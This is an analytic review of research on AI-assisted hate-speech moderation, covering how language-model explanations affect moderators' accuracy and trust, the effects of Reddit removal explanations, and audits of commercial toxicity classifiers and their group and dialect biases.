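The experts' explanations improved accuracy by 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the harmless posts that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations improved it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, which may be because of how the model's own accuracy compared with the workers'.

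| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations that were correct | Workers' accuracy with them | Workers' accuracy with expert explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Where the model made no mistakes, its explanations worked as well as the experts'. The more mistakes it made, the further its readers fell behind. (These accuracies reduce the workers' four possible labels to two, which may be why they don't quite match the gains above.)

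The effect is clearer in single posts. On a post that stereotypes transgender people, GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy by 20.5 points. On another toxic post, GPT-3.5 described the text as harmless, and accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 55.4% among workers with no help. The wrong explanation led more people to miss a toxic post, which is the reverse of justifying a flag.

Workers' opinions did not reflect this difference in quality. About 78% of those given expert explanations and 77% of those given GPT-3.5's agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, even though 40% of GPT-3.5's explanations were wrong on the posts with subtle stereotypes. A platform that surveyed its moderators would have concluded that the two kinds of explanation were equally good.

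The model in *BiasX* first wrote whether a post was offensive and then wrote an explanation to fit, so it could describe a post as harmless. An explainer that can only justify a classifier's flags would have been wrong on all ten of the toxic-looking harmless posts if the classifier had flagged them.

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) found a larger average gain in accuracy than *BiasX* did. Its software, trained on examples produced by GPT-4o, highlights words that show the intent behind a post, such as a threat or a demeaning comparison. 100 crowdworkers judged about 63 posts each in seven settings, three of which were controls that showed random highlights or random scores.

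| Help shown | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 | – |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 | – |

Accuracy with intent tags was 12 points higher than with no help and nine points higher than the classifier's 70%. Tags for the group that a post mentions did little to improve accuracy, which makes sense because harmless posts also mention groups. The random tags served as a control and showed that highlighting alone doesn't make people more careful.

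People could tell random tags from real ones, and they rated the random tags as much less useful. They could not tell random confidence scores from real ones, and rated the classifier's real scores 3.08 out of 5 and the random ones 3.12. Readers can easily see when a tag is on the wrong word, but they have no way to check a confidence score against the post.

Random tags are not a hard test, though. A language model explaining a wrong flag will use words that make the flag look justified, as Calabrese and colleagues did by hand. The posts were also easier to judge than usual in one respect, because Carvallo and colleagues used only those on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed.

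### Structure, length and reading time

Explanations slowed the crowdworkers. Intent tags added about six seconds per post, an increase of 23%, and the explanations in *BiasX* added four or five. Only the Snapchat moderators became faster. They probably knew what to look for, so the tags helped them find it sooner, while the crowdworkers used the tags to reconsider their judgments. A platform may therefore not gain both speed and accuracy.

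Reading accounts for only part of the extra time. In *BiasX*, workers who saw just the name of the targeted group also took about four seconds longer, although they had only a word or two to read. They gained no accuracy, and 56% of them found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw a full explanation. A hint that leaves workers to figure out the rest may be worse than a full explanation.

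People don't always finish long explanations. In Wang and colleagues' study, the step-by-step arguments for both sides averaged 173 words in total, against 75 for the short pair and 28 for the context. Some of the long ones ran past the end of a phone screen, and in 69 of the 300 ratings the rater had not scrolled down to the rest. The argument for "hateful" came first, so some of these people may have read only that side. Without their ratings, the number of changed judgements fell further. That could be because the full text helped, or because people who scroll are more careful in general.

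The format of an explanation can also affect how moderators feel. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 people to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful, six of them wrongly. All 12 were about Asia or Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Self-reported negative feelings rose about half as much among participants who saw the classifier's most influential words highlighted as among those who saw no explanation. The researchers think that highlights may let people judge a tweet without taking in all of its meaning. If so, a moderator who reads only the highlighted words may feel less distress but miss that a writer is quoting someone else.

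Another group saw a counterfactual explanation, an edited version of the tweet that the classifier would no longer flag. Their agreement with stereotypes about Asian people rose about twice as much as it did without an explanation, though both increases were small. One edit removed only the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" and kept an insult to Chinese people, so participants may have thought the insult was acceptable. Nguyen and colleagues also found more signs of unequal effects on Asian and non-Asian participants with these edits than with highlights. A platform could therefore choose a format that helps moderators on average but is harder on those the posts attack.

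### Showing the case against the flag

Wang and colleagues recommend showing the arguments for both labels side by side. In their experiment, this removed most of the shift in the mean ratings. But with short arguments, people told hateful and normal tweets apart about as well as they did with no explanation: their ratings of the two differed by 0.83 points, against 0.80. Two opposing arguments can cancel each other out, giving moderators more to read without improving their judgement. Step-by-step arguments for both labels did a little better, with a difference of 0.98 points.

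A newer experiment gives stronger support for showing both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people who report illegal posts. In the EU, people must give a reason when they do this. The researchers asked 450 participants in Germany to find two illegal posts in a feed of 12 and choose the law each one broke. The cases included hate speech, incitement, banned symbols and drug sales.

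One group had no help. In the second group, an assistant suggested one law and gave a short reason for it. In the third, the assistant listed points for and against several laws without preselecting one. For each participant with an assistant, the researchers made its advice wrong on one of the two posts. The wrong law was the same in both assisted groups, and the lists in the third group favoured it.

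| Assistant's advice | One suggestion with a reason | Points for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Participants who saw both sides chose the correct law far more often when the advice was wrong. They did slightly worse when it was right, but that difference could be due to chance. They were also slower, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when the advice was right.

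The better design depends on how often the assistant is right. If that probability is *q*, the expected accuracy is:

one suggestion = 86.7*q* + 46.0(1 − *q*)

both sides = 82.0*q* + 74.0(1 − *q*)

The two methods produce equally many correct answers when *q*, the share of suggestions that are right, is about 0.86. If more than about one suggestion in seven is wrong, showing both sides produces more correct answers. Classifiers for rare hate speech are wrong much more often than that, so a platform that applied this result to flags would show both sides almost every time.

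This result is weak evidence about flags, however. The assistant gave advice only on posts that really were illegal, and its error was naming the wrong law, so participants never had to reject a flag on a harmless post. The single suggestion was also preselected in the form, which may explain part of the difference, rather than the missing counterarguments.

Seeing both sides didn't make participants more lenient. When the wrong advice was to apply an overly broad law, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Sekwenz and colleagues also had two people grade the reasons participants wrote for their reports. The reasons were no better with either assistant than with none, so people can make a better decision without being able to justify it better.

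### Information instead of a verdict

A language model can also help moderators by giving them information they lack, without arguing for a label. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the context-only text produced the widest gap between hateful and normal tweets, 1.23 points, even though it was the least popular kind and much of it only summarised the tweet. However, many hateful tweets became "not hateful" by the count of changed judgements, though that count is a noisier measure than the gap.

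Context should matter most to moderators who don't share the writer's culture. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, had GPT-4o search the web and write neutral background notes on Korean comments for non-Koreans. One comment called for rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators". Participants in an early test took this as offensive, but in Korea the phrase refers to people who helped the Japanese colonial government, and the comment is not considered hateful. In a very small test, three people judged 12 comments without notes and then the same 12 with them. Their accuracy rose from 22% to 61%, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the comments twice.

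Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to point out evidence overlooked in an existing verdict. In their test, 232 participants judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. All of them saw a verdict from one demographic group of annotators, whose judgements sometimes differed from the majority's. With only that verdict, participants matched the majority 49.8% of the time. Adding short notes on overlooked signs of toxicity raised this to 60.9%. When participants instead saw a strong model's prediction without a reason, the figure was 48.2%.

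This is good evidence that the content of an explanation can help, because the bare prediction in theory contained more useful information, yet people made no use of it. Guo and colleagues rewarded their model for adding information that the first verdict lacked, and for adding nothing when there was nothing to add, which is almost the opposite of what a justifying explainer does. A platform could apply this to flags by having the second model point out what the classifier may have missed, such as a quotation, a joke or the post being answered. Nobody has tested this on hate speech flags, and the participants were still wrong on almost two conversations in five.

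### Has anyone repeated this with current models?

Nobody seems to have repeated the GPT-3 persuasion experiment with a current model. The 2025 studies of hate speech used GPT-4o, which is also outdated, and Guo and colleagues used a model with only 8 billion parameters. Sekwenz and colleagues planned the assistant's mistakes in advance, so their result reflects the design of the form more than any model's ability.

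*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) is the closest thing to a recent test of persuasion, but it is about decisions in general. Explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at relying on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. The explanations also made response times longer and less predictable, which would be a problem for a platform planning its staffing.

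Better models could make explanations more helpful or more misleading. A current model that is free to disagree with the classifier should make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did in *BiasX*, which should help its readers. But if the model has to defend every flag, it may write better arguments for the wrong ones. GPT-3's step-by-step defence of a wrong label had little effect on how people judged normal tweets, perhaps because the reasoning was clumsy, and a stronger model's defence might be more convincing.

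The missing experiment would use professional moderators and a realistic share of wrong flags. One group would read explanations from a model that has to justify every flag, another would read explanations from the same model when it is allowed to reject the flag, and a third would see only the posts. Calabrese and colleagues have shown that a company will let its moderators take part in such a study.

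## Reddit's removal explanations: what users learn and whom they trust

Besides helping moderators check flags, explanations can tell authors why their posts were removed. Much of the evidence about authors comes from Reddit, where each community, or subreddit, has its own rules and volunteer moderators. Some moderators explain removals in a public comment or private message and others give no explanation, so researchers can compare what the authors do next.

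### Fewer removals afterwards

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied removal explanations using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They identified what the explanations contained with topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share. Post authors could learn about the community's norms from many of the explanations. The researchers then used regression models to examine how explanations related to whether the author posted again and whether moderators removed a later post.

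Users who received an explanation for a removed post had lower odds of having another post removed. Whether a person or a bot sent the explanation made no significant difference to this result. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert concluded that moderators may be giving too few explanations.

Some of the drop in removals could come from people who stopped posting rather than people who learned the rules. *The Benefits of Explainable Content Moderation*, a blog summary of the paper, notes that an explanation sometimes put people off posting again, while those whose posts were removed silently kept posting as long as they didn't notice.

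*Balancing Acts* (Shan and Qiu, 2026) offers better evidence of learning. Shan and Qiu followed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits and looked at both their rule violations and the popularity of their later posts. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their later posts earned more upvotes, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), a summary from Qiu's university. Both changes were larger when moderators had explained the removal or pointed to guidelines. Posting less wouldn't by itself make each post more popular, so these users had probably learned something about what their community wanted.

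### People who see someone else's explanation

On Reddit, an explanation posted as a public comment also reaches other people in the discussion. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied these readers in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), using 13 months of data from two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science. The data covered 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users.

Researchers found 636 removal explanations from June 2022. They defined bystanders as people who had commented in the same discussions, except those whose posts had been removed. They matched these bystanders with similar users who had not commented in any such discussion, and compared the two groups over the following six months. The bystanders posted more and interacted more with others, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly.

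The method may explain part of the increase in posting. Every bystander had, by definition, commented on the day the comparison started. The matched users needed only to have posted in the previous six months, and the researchers gave each a random start date, so some may already have lost interest in the subreddit. Matching on past activity reduces this problem but may not remove it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reading an explanation from that of seeing a removal.

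Shan and Qiu did find that users learned from the removal of other people's posts. But they found that seeing those removals strengthened the effect of a user's own removal, and most bystanders had presumably not lost a post, so the two results are not quite in conflict. For now, there is still little reason to expect public explanations to improve the behaviour of people who only read them.

### Moderators choose whom to answer

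None of these researchers assigned explanations at random, so the people who received one may already have differed from the rest. In a 2019 MetaFilter discussion of the paper, a moderator of two subreddits with about 175,000 and 50,000 subscribers described becoming "much more selective" about explaining removals, to save time and sanity. A former moderator had given up on some users, writing that "Reasons are for reasonable people". A few forum comments can't show how common such selectiveness is, but it could easily make the results misleading.

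Removal explanations can appear to work even when they have no effect, if moderators send them mostly to people who were already less likely to lose another post. Suppose moderators remove one post each from 100 newcomers and 100 habitual rule-breakers, and that 30 of the newcomers and 70 of the rule-breakers will lose another post whether or not they get an explanation. If the moderators send explanations to 80 of the newcomers and 20 of the rule-breakers, 38% of the people who get one will lose another post, compared with 62% of those who don't.

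Subreddits whose moderators explain removals may also have clearer rules and more patient members. A regression can adjust for differences that researchers can measure, such as how often someone posts, but not for a moderator's hunch that a particular user will listen.

Shan and Qiu partly address this problem by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a user's behaviour after a removal with the change over the same period among users who had nothing removed. This controls for stable differences between people, such as a general tendency to break rules, so it gives fairly good evidence about the effect of removal itself. The evidence about explanations is weaker because the moderators still decided which removals to explain.

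Explaining removals also takes work, and Reddit's moderators are volunteers. In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether it is "fair for us to expect them to take on these increased responsibilities." This is a good argument for automating the writing. A language model can write a polite reason for every removal, including those where a person would expect only abuse in reply. But if moderators have been explaining mainly to people who were likely to listen, the average benefit would fall once everyone received an explanation.

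### Karma limits are not hate speech

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of Reddit's removal explanations, found that few concerned anything like hate speech. It collected 11.8 million explanations from 61,261 subreddits between 2021 and 2025. About half concerned the author's account, which was too new, unverified or short of karma, the score users earn from other people's votes. Another 17% concerned formatting. Only about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content, and hate speech would be just part of that.

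Reddit moderators can set a bot to remove posts from accounts with karma below a certain score and to tell the author so. This explanation is faithful because the low score caused the removal, and the author can check it and knows what to do about it. A classify-then-explain pipeline doesn't guarantee that its explanation gives the actual cause of the removal, and the author of a flagged post may reasonably dispute whether it attacks anyone. The benefits found on Reddit could therefore be much smaller for hate speech.

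Zhou and colleagues looked at harmful content separately. They gave each user three scores between 0 and 1. "Self-censorship" measures an unusually large drop in posting, and "resistance" measures an unusually high rate of further removals. "Compliance" is high when the other two are low.

| Reason for removal | Self-censorship | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting or structure | 0.081 | 0.878 |
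| Harmful or illegal content | 0.145 | 0.765 |

After a removal for harmful content, people were more likely to withdraw and less likely to keep participating within the rules. This group also had the highest average resistance score, at 0.097. These figures suggest that the people a hate speech system deals with are harder to teach than those who break formatting rules. They can't show whether explaining a removal was better than not explaining it, because every user in the data had received an explanation.

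Longer messages were associated with more resistance, and the association was nearly five times as strong for harmful content as for account problems. Zhou and colleagues think an elaborate justification may provoke people by signaling how serious the matter is. Moderators may also write their longest messages to the worst offenders, which would produce the same pattern even if length had no effect on resistance.

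A longer message doesn't necessarily give more reasons, and messages with more causal reasoning were associated with less resistance overall. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A platform could sensibly keep its hate speech notices short, but these results aren't strong evidence that giving a longer reason would do harm.

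A study limited to hateful posts should be possible. *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit* drew on more than a million submissions and found that attacks on other people's identities were associated with deletion. Users deleted some of the posts themselves, so researchers would first have to separate those deletions from removals by moderators.

### What 907 users thought of their removals

People's behaviour shows little about whether they accept a decision. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) wrote to Reddit users within hours of a removal and received 907 usable responses. About 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. In their written comments, 37% said they didn't understand why moderators had removed the post.

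About 360 respondents (39.7%) had received an explanation. They were more likely to think the removal was fair (standardised coefficient 0.384). Given how widely answers varied, that is a large difference, roughly one point on the five-point scale. Receiving an explanation was much more weakly linked to respondents' stated willingness to post again (coefficient 0.088, or about a quarter of a point).

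Part of the difference in perceived fairness may come from simply being told about the removal. Reddit did not automatically notify users when their posts were removed, and 379 respondents first learned of the removal from the survey invitation. Nearly all of them were probably among the 547 respondents who received no explanation, in which case about two thirds of that group learned of the removal this way. Respondents who had noticed the removal earlier were also more likely to call it fair. A notice that gives no reason might therefore provide some of the benefit attributed to explanations.

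The content of the explanation still mattered. Of the people who had received one, 64% said they learned something new from it, and they rated the removal as fairer than the other recipients did. According to Zhou and colleagues, Gonçalves and colleagues found in 2023 that referring people to general community guidelines made a deletion seem less fair, while a transparent explanation improved trust. A notice that reads only "this post breaks our hate speech rule" probably won't do much for fairness or trust.

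Respondents who had read the subreddit's rules before posting were less likely to think the removal fair, with a coefficient of −0.314. Jhaver and colleagues found this surprising. Some respondents complained that the rules were subjective, or that they had followed them and had their post removed anyway. Perhaps people who know a rule are better at recognising a bad decision, or they may resent a removal more after trying to comply. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers did not check whether any of the removals were correct.

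The sample also limits what the survey can show. Only 8.2% of the people contacted took part, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Of the participants, 81% were men and 55% were under 25.

### Do people mind hearing from a bot?

The survey found no sign that users resent automated explanations. Of the respondents who received an explanation, about half thought a bot had sent it, a fifth thought a person had, and the rest weren't sure. These groups did not differ significantly in how fair they found the removal. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that this is because moderators often paste in ready-made texts, so messages from people and bots look much the same.

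Zhou and colleagues found that users responded better to bots. Compliance scores were 0.045 higher after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from an account shared by a team of moderators. Users were also less likely to withdraw after a bot's message. The researchers think a bot seems to apply a rule without judging the person, while a team account, which is neither clearly human nor clearly automated, may make an appeal feel hopeless.

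However, bots and people sent their messages about different things.

| Sender | Explanations | About account problems | About harmful or illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 10,163,786 | 55.1% | 0.5% |
| Shared team account | 557,065 | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| Personal account | 1,074,185 | 15.4% | 3.8% |

It's easier to comply after a message about a new account than after one about harmful content, so some of the bots' advantage must come from this difference. The difference can't explain the whole advantage, because bots also did better within each category of violation, and their lead was largest for harmful content. But bots probably catch the obvious cases of harmful content, such as posts with a banned word, and leave human moderators the arguable ones, whose authors have more reason to feel wronged.

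The researchers also identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the account name. This method doesn't distinguish a language model that writes a new reason for each post from a program that sends the same sentence every time. The result is reassuring about automation in general, but we can infer little from it about fluent, personalised explanations. Messages that addressed the user directly and positively were associated with more resistance, especially after serious violations, so a chatbot's friendly manner might not help.

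### Trust that depends on being right

Fairness, compliance and trust are different things, and none of them shows whether people's trust is warranted. Trust is warranted when it rises for correct removals and falls for wrong ones.

Average trust can be a misleading measure of this. In the invented example below, people rate their trust in a removal from 1 to 5 after reading one of two notices or no notice. The 19% is the precision of the classifier in the worked example.

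| Notice | Trust in correct removals | Trust in wrong removals | Average if 19% are correct | Average if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.59 | 3.30 |

Notice B helps people tell wrong removals from correct ones, while notice A makes them trust both equally. A platform that measured only average trust would still choose notice A at either level of precision. When most removals are wrong, a good explanation should reduce average trust.

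The Reddit studies can't show which kind of notice moderators were sending. The companion survey measured perceived fairness and intentions. The studies of later behaviour measured posts, removals or upvotes, and in them a later removal counts against the user even if the moderator was wrong. If explanations had taught people to avoid harmless topics because moderators had wrongly removed posts about them, the studies would have recorded this as an improvement.

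Experiments on AI moderators measure trust more directly, but a rise in trust isn't necessarily warranted. According to Zhou and colleagues, Molina and Sundar showed in 2022 that people's trust depends on the associations that come to mind when they learn who or what made the decision. One person may think of machines as consistent and another as unable to understand jokes. These associations don't depend on whether the particular decision is correct.

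Molina and Sundar also found that letting users give feedback increased their sense of control. That could support warranted trust if the feedback led to mistakes being corrected. If nobody acted on it, users would only feel in control. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures (2025)* complained about this kind of uncertainty on TikTok: "You click a button to appeal, and what happens after that, you don't know." Participants widely agreed that a lack of transparency erodes trust, but the study did not measure trust with and without explanations.

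Newer evidence about explanations written by a language model comes from another field. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment on charts that show how a machine learning model reached its result. The 128 participants saw charts with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. Participants with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

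These were participants' own ratings, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure people's understanding objectively. Feeling better informed may have been enough to raise trust. They distinguish trust from appropriate reliance, which means accepting accurate advice and rejecting inaccurate advice. The result makes it plausible that a current model's removal notices would also raise users' trust, but not that they would help users recognise a wrong removal. Crowdworkers who judged posts beside GPT-3's arguments moved towards whichever label the arguments supported, and users whose harmless posts are removed might be persuaded in the same way.

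Persuading users to accept removals would be a bad outcome if many of them have good reason to object. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted and collected 448, most of them about the Israel-Palestine conflict. Ten other Arab annotators judged each post. About 60% of the annotators saw no violation of Facebook's rules, and 71% personally thought the posts needed no moderation.

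People probably supplied the deletions they most objected to, and annotators may have sympathised with the posts' politics, so this isn't an estimate of how often Facebook is wrong. But it shows how much a platform and the people it affects can differ in how they interpret a rule. If an explanation only made people more willing to accept these deletions, it would hide a disagreement that Facebook ought to know about.

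Sekwenz and colleagues came closer to measuring warranted trust when they gave people correct advice about one illegal post and wrong advice about another. But their participants were reporting other people's posts, not responding to the removal of their own. A platform could run the equivalent test on users whose posts it removes by randomly sending some a bare notice and others a specific reason. In the EU, where the law requires reasons, it could instead vary how the reasons are written. Independent reviewers would then judge whether a sample of the removals was correct, without knowing which notice each user had received. If the explanations work as they should, they will increase appeals against wrong removals and reduce appeals against correct ones.

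## An audit of commercial classifiers: who is wrongly flagged, and whether explanations help

Wrong removals usually affect some groups more than others. If a classifier wrongly flags one group's posts twice as often as another's, a clear notice may help each person who receives it without narrowing the gap. Many websites rent a classifier from a technology company instead of building one. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive audit of these commercial services.

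### Five services and five million queries

Hartmann and colleagues tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and the Perspective API from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. A website sends text to one of these services and gets back scores for categories such as hate, insults and threats. The website sets its own thresholds and decides what happens to posts that score above them. Any of the five services could be the first stage of a classify-then-explain pipeline.

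The auditors sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four collections of labelled texts. Civil Comments contains long comments in which the abuse is mostly open, and HateXplain contains short posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains posts that imply stereotypes, and ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences that demean groups without using slurs. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the share of hateful texts that the service missed.

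| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | – |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

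(OpenAI's ToxiGen cell is empty because the published error rates contradict the published accuracy.)

Amazon's result on Civil Comments may overstate how well its service performs. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), a smaller audit from the year before, raised the suspicion that Amazon had trained the service on those comments. The HateXplain results are more worrying, because even the best service flagged 41% of the posts counted as not hateful. These appear to be only the posts that annotators had called normal, since the published accuracies imply that the auditors counted the dataset's offensive posts as hateful.

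Some of the errors come from the threshold, not the classifier's scores. Perspective missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful sentences, yet it usually scored them higher than harmless ones (AUC 0.83). A customer with a lower threshold would have caught many more. But of the five companies, only Jigsaw gave its customers real guidance on choosing a threshold.

### Which groups the errors fall on

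The audit covers eight groups that posts mention. It reports most group results as "pinned" AUC, which the auditors calculated on a mixture of half posts about the group and half posts from the whole collection. These are the results for ToxiGen, in per cent:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80 | 75 | 65 | 86 | 85 |
| Black | 68 | 66 | 66 | 87 | 75 |
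| Disabled | 80 | 41 | 68 | 93 | 82 |
| Female | 86 | 76 | 71 | 82 | 90 |
| Jewish | 77 | 49 | 64 | 86 | 81 |
| Latino | 71 | 73 | 57 | 86 | 72 |
| LGBTQ+ | 69 | 57 | 49 | 86 | 73 |
| Muslim | 75 | 50 | 61 | 85 | 86 |

A score of 50 is no better than chance. OpenAI's service treated the groups most evenly, while Google's did worse than chance on sentences about disabled and Jewish people. ToxiGen has 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of its flags were wrong.

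Google's result is so extreme that it may have another cause. The service has categories called "health" and "religion and belief", and a harmless sentence about disabled or Jewish people could reasonably score high in them. The auditors chose the categories that best matched each collection and got similar results with other choices. Even so, they wrote in the 2024 paper that they could not "entirely rule out an error on our end".

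A low pinned AUC also doesn't show whether a service wrongly flags harmless posts about a group, misses attacks on it, or both. The auditors write that posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people are flagged too often. They also write that most services miss too many attacks on disabled people, and that mainly Microsoft's misses too many attacks on Asian and Latino people. They publish few of the underlying rates for each group, so readers can't check how large these gaps are.

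### Changing one word

In a second experiment, the auditors replaced the name of a minority in a sentence with that of a majority group and compared the scores. This avoids the problem that posts about one group may be harder to judge than posts about another. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The minority version did not always score higher. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun".

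Most of the average differences were small, but some words had a much larger effect. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences about straight people. That increase would lift a sentence from 0.60 to 0.84, above the 0.80 threshold in the worked example. For the label "LGBTQ+", the difference was only 0.05. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

The auditors then used SHAP to find the words behind the mistakes. In the ToxiGen sentences that the services wrongly flagged, words such as "gay", "jews", "hindu" and "disabled" raised the score most. In the hateful sentences that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered it. The auditors ran SHAP only on mistakes, so these results can't show whether the same words matter as much when a service is right. The word swaps are better evidence that the services rely on group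 names.

### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and implicit hate

Two of the auditors read 928 wrong flags and 1,086 missed posts and sorted them by type. Counter-speech, which opposes hateful statements and often quotes them, made up 6% to 9% of each service's wrong flags. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, made up to 10%. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's wrong flags, and descriptions of hateful events or topics accounted for 35% of Google's. Among the missed posts, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, such as sarcasm or stereotypes without a slur.

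The readers also judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful after all, and were unsure about another 11%, so the error rates in the first table are probably a little too high.

These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service flags counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. HateCheck, the set of test cases by Röttger and colleagues, measures those rates directly. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), the four models Röttger's team tested in 2021 classified only 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly, and the two commercial services did worst.

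Newer models still make mistakes on counter-speech. Wang and Song found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four language models they tested in September 2026, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its stated reasons mentioned the quotation but still classed the post as hateful. A user who received such a reason could at least see the mistake, and would have a strong argument for an appeal.

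### The services in late 2026

Perspective, one of the five services, will close on 31 December 2026, according to its team's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The team offers no help with moving to another product. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Researchers will miss it too, since it was the best classifier in the Twitter audit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats its closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure.

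OpenAI now has a newer moderation model, omni-moderation, so the 2024 results for its older one are mainly of historical interest. Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose which versions of their models the auditors tested, so their customers can't easily tell whether the 2024 figures describe the current products without repeating the tests.

### How dialect bias gets into a classifier

The audit measured bias according to which groups posts mentioned, but a classifier can also be biased against the people who write the posts. The best-known example is bias against people who write in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak.

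In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that annotators of widely used hate speech datasets had disproportionately given toxic labels to tweets with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on the data learned the same association. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, these classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English or by people who identified themselves as African American. Also in 2019, Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

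Suppose annotators read 1,000 harmless posts in African American English and 1,000 in other English, and wrongly label 100 of the first group and 50 of the second as offensive. A classifier trained on these labels can reproduce them more accurately if it raises a post's offensiveness score whenever it finds spellings or verb forms typical of African American English. If the same annotators also labelled the test set, many of the resulting wrong flags will be counted as correct, so making the classifier more biased could improve its measured accuracy.

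Sap and colleagues also found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when told which dialect it was probably written in. Some of the bias therefore came from annotators reading unfamiliar speech without context, which better instructions can partly fix. Some of it probably also comes from annotators' racist beliefs. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of such beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Their labels would teach a classifier to flag harmless posts by Black users and miss attacks on Black people.

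### Do language models repeat the pattern?

Language models still show dialect bias, although they learn from far more text than these datasets contain. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, which changed some of the models' hate speech labels. The share of changed labels varied between ethnicities, and larger models' labels were more stable.

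Telling a language model which dialect a text uses may have the opposite effect from telling a person. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave models tweets with the same intent in African American and standard English. The models associated the two dialects with different stereotypes, and naming the dialects made the bias worse. Extra training reduced this bias for some traits when models received one tweet at a time, but less reliably when they received both versions together.

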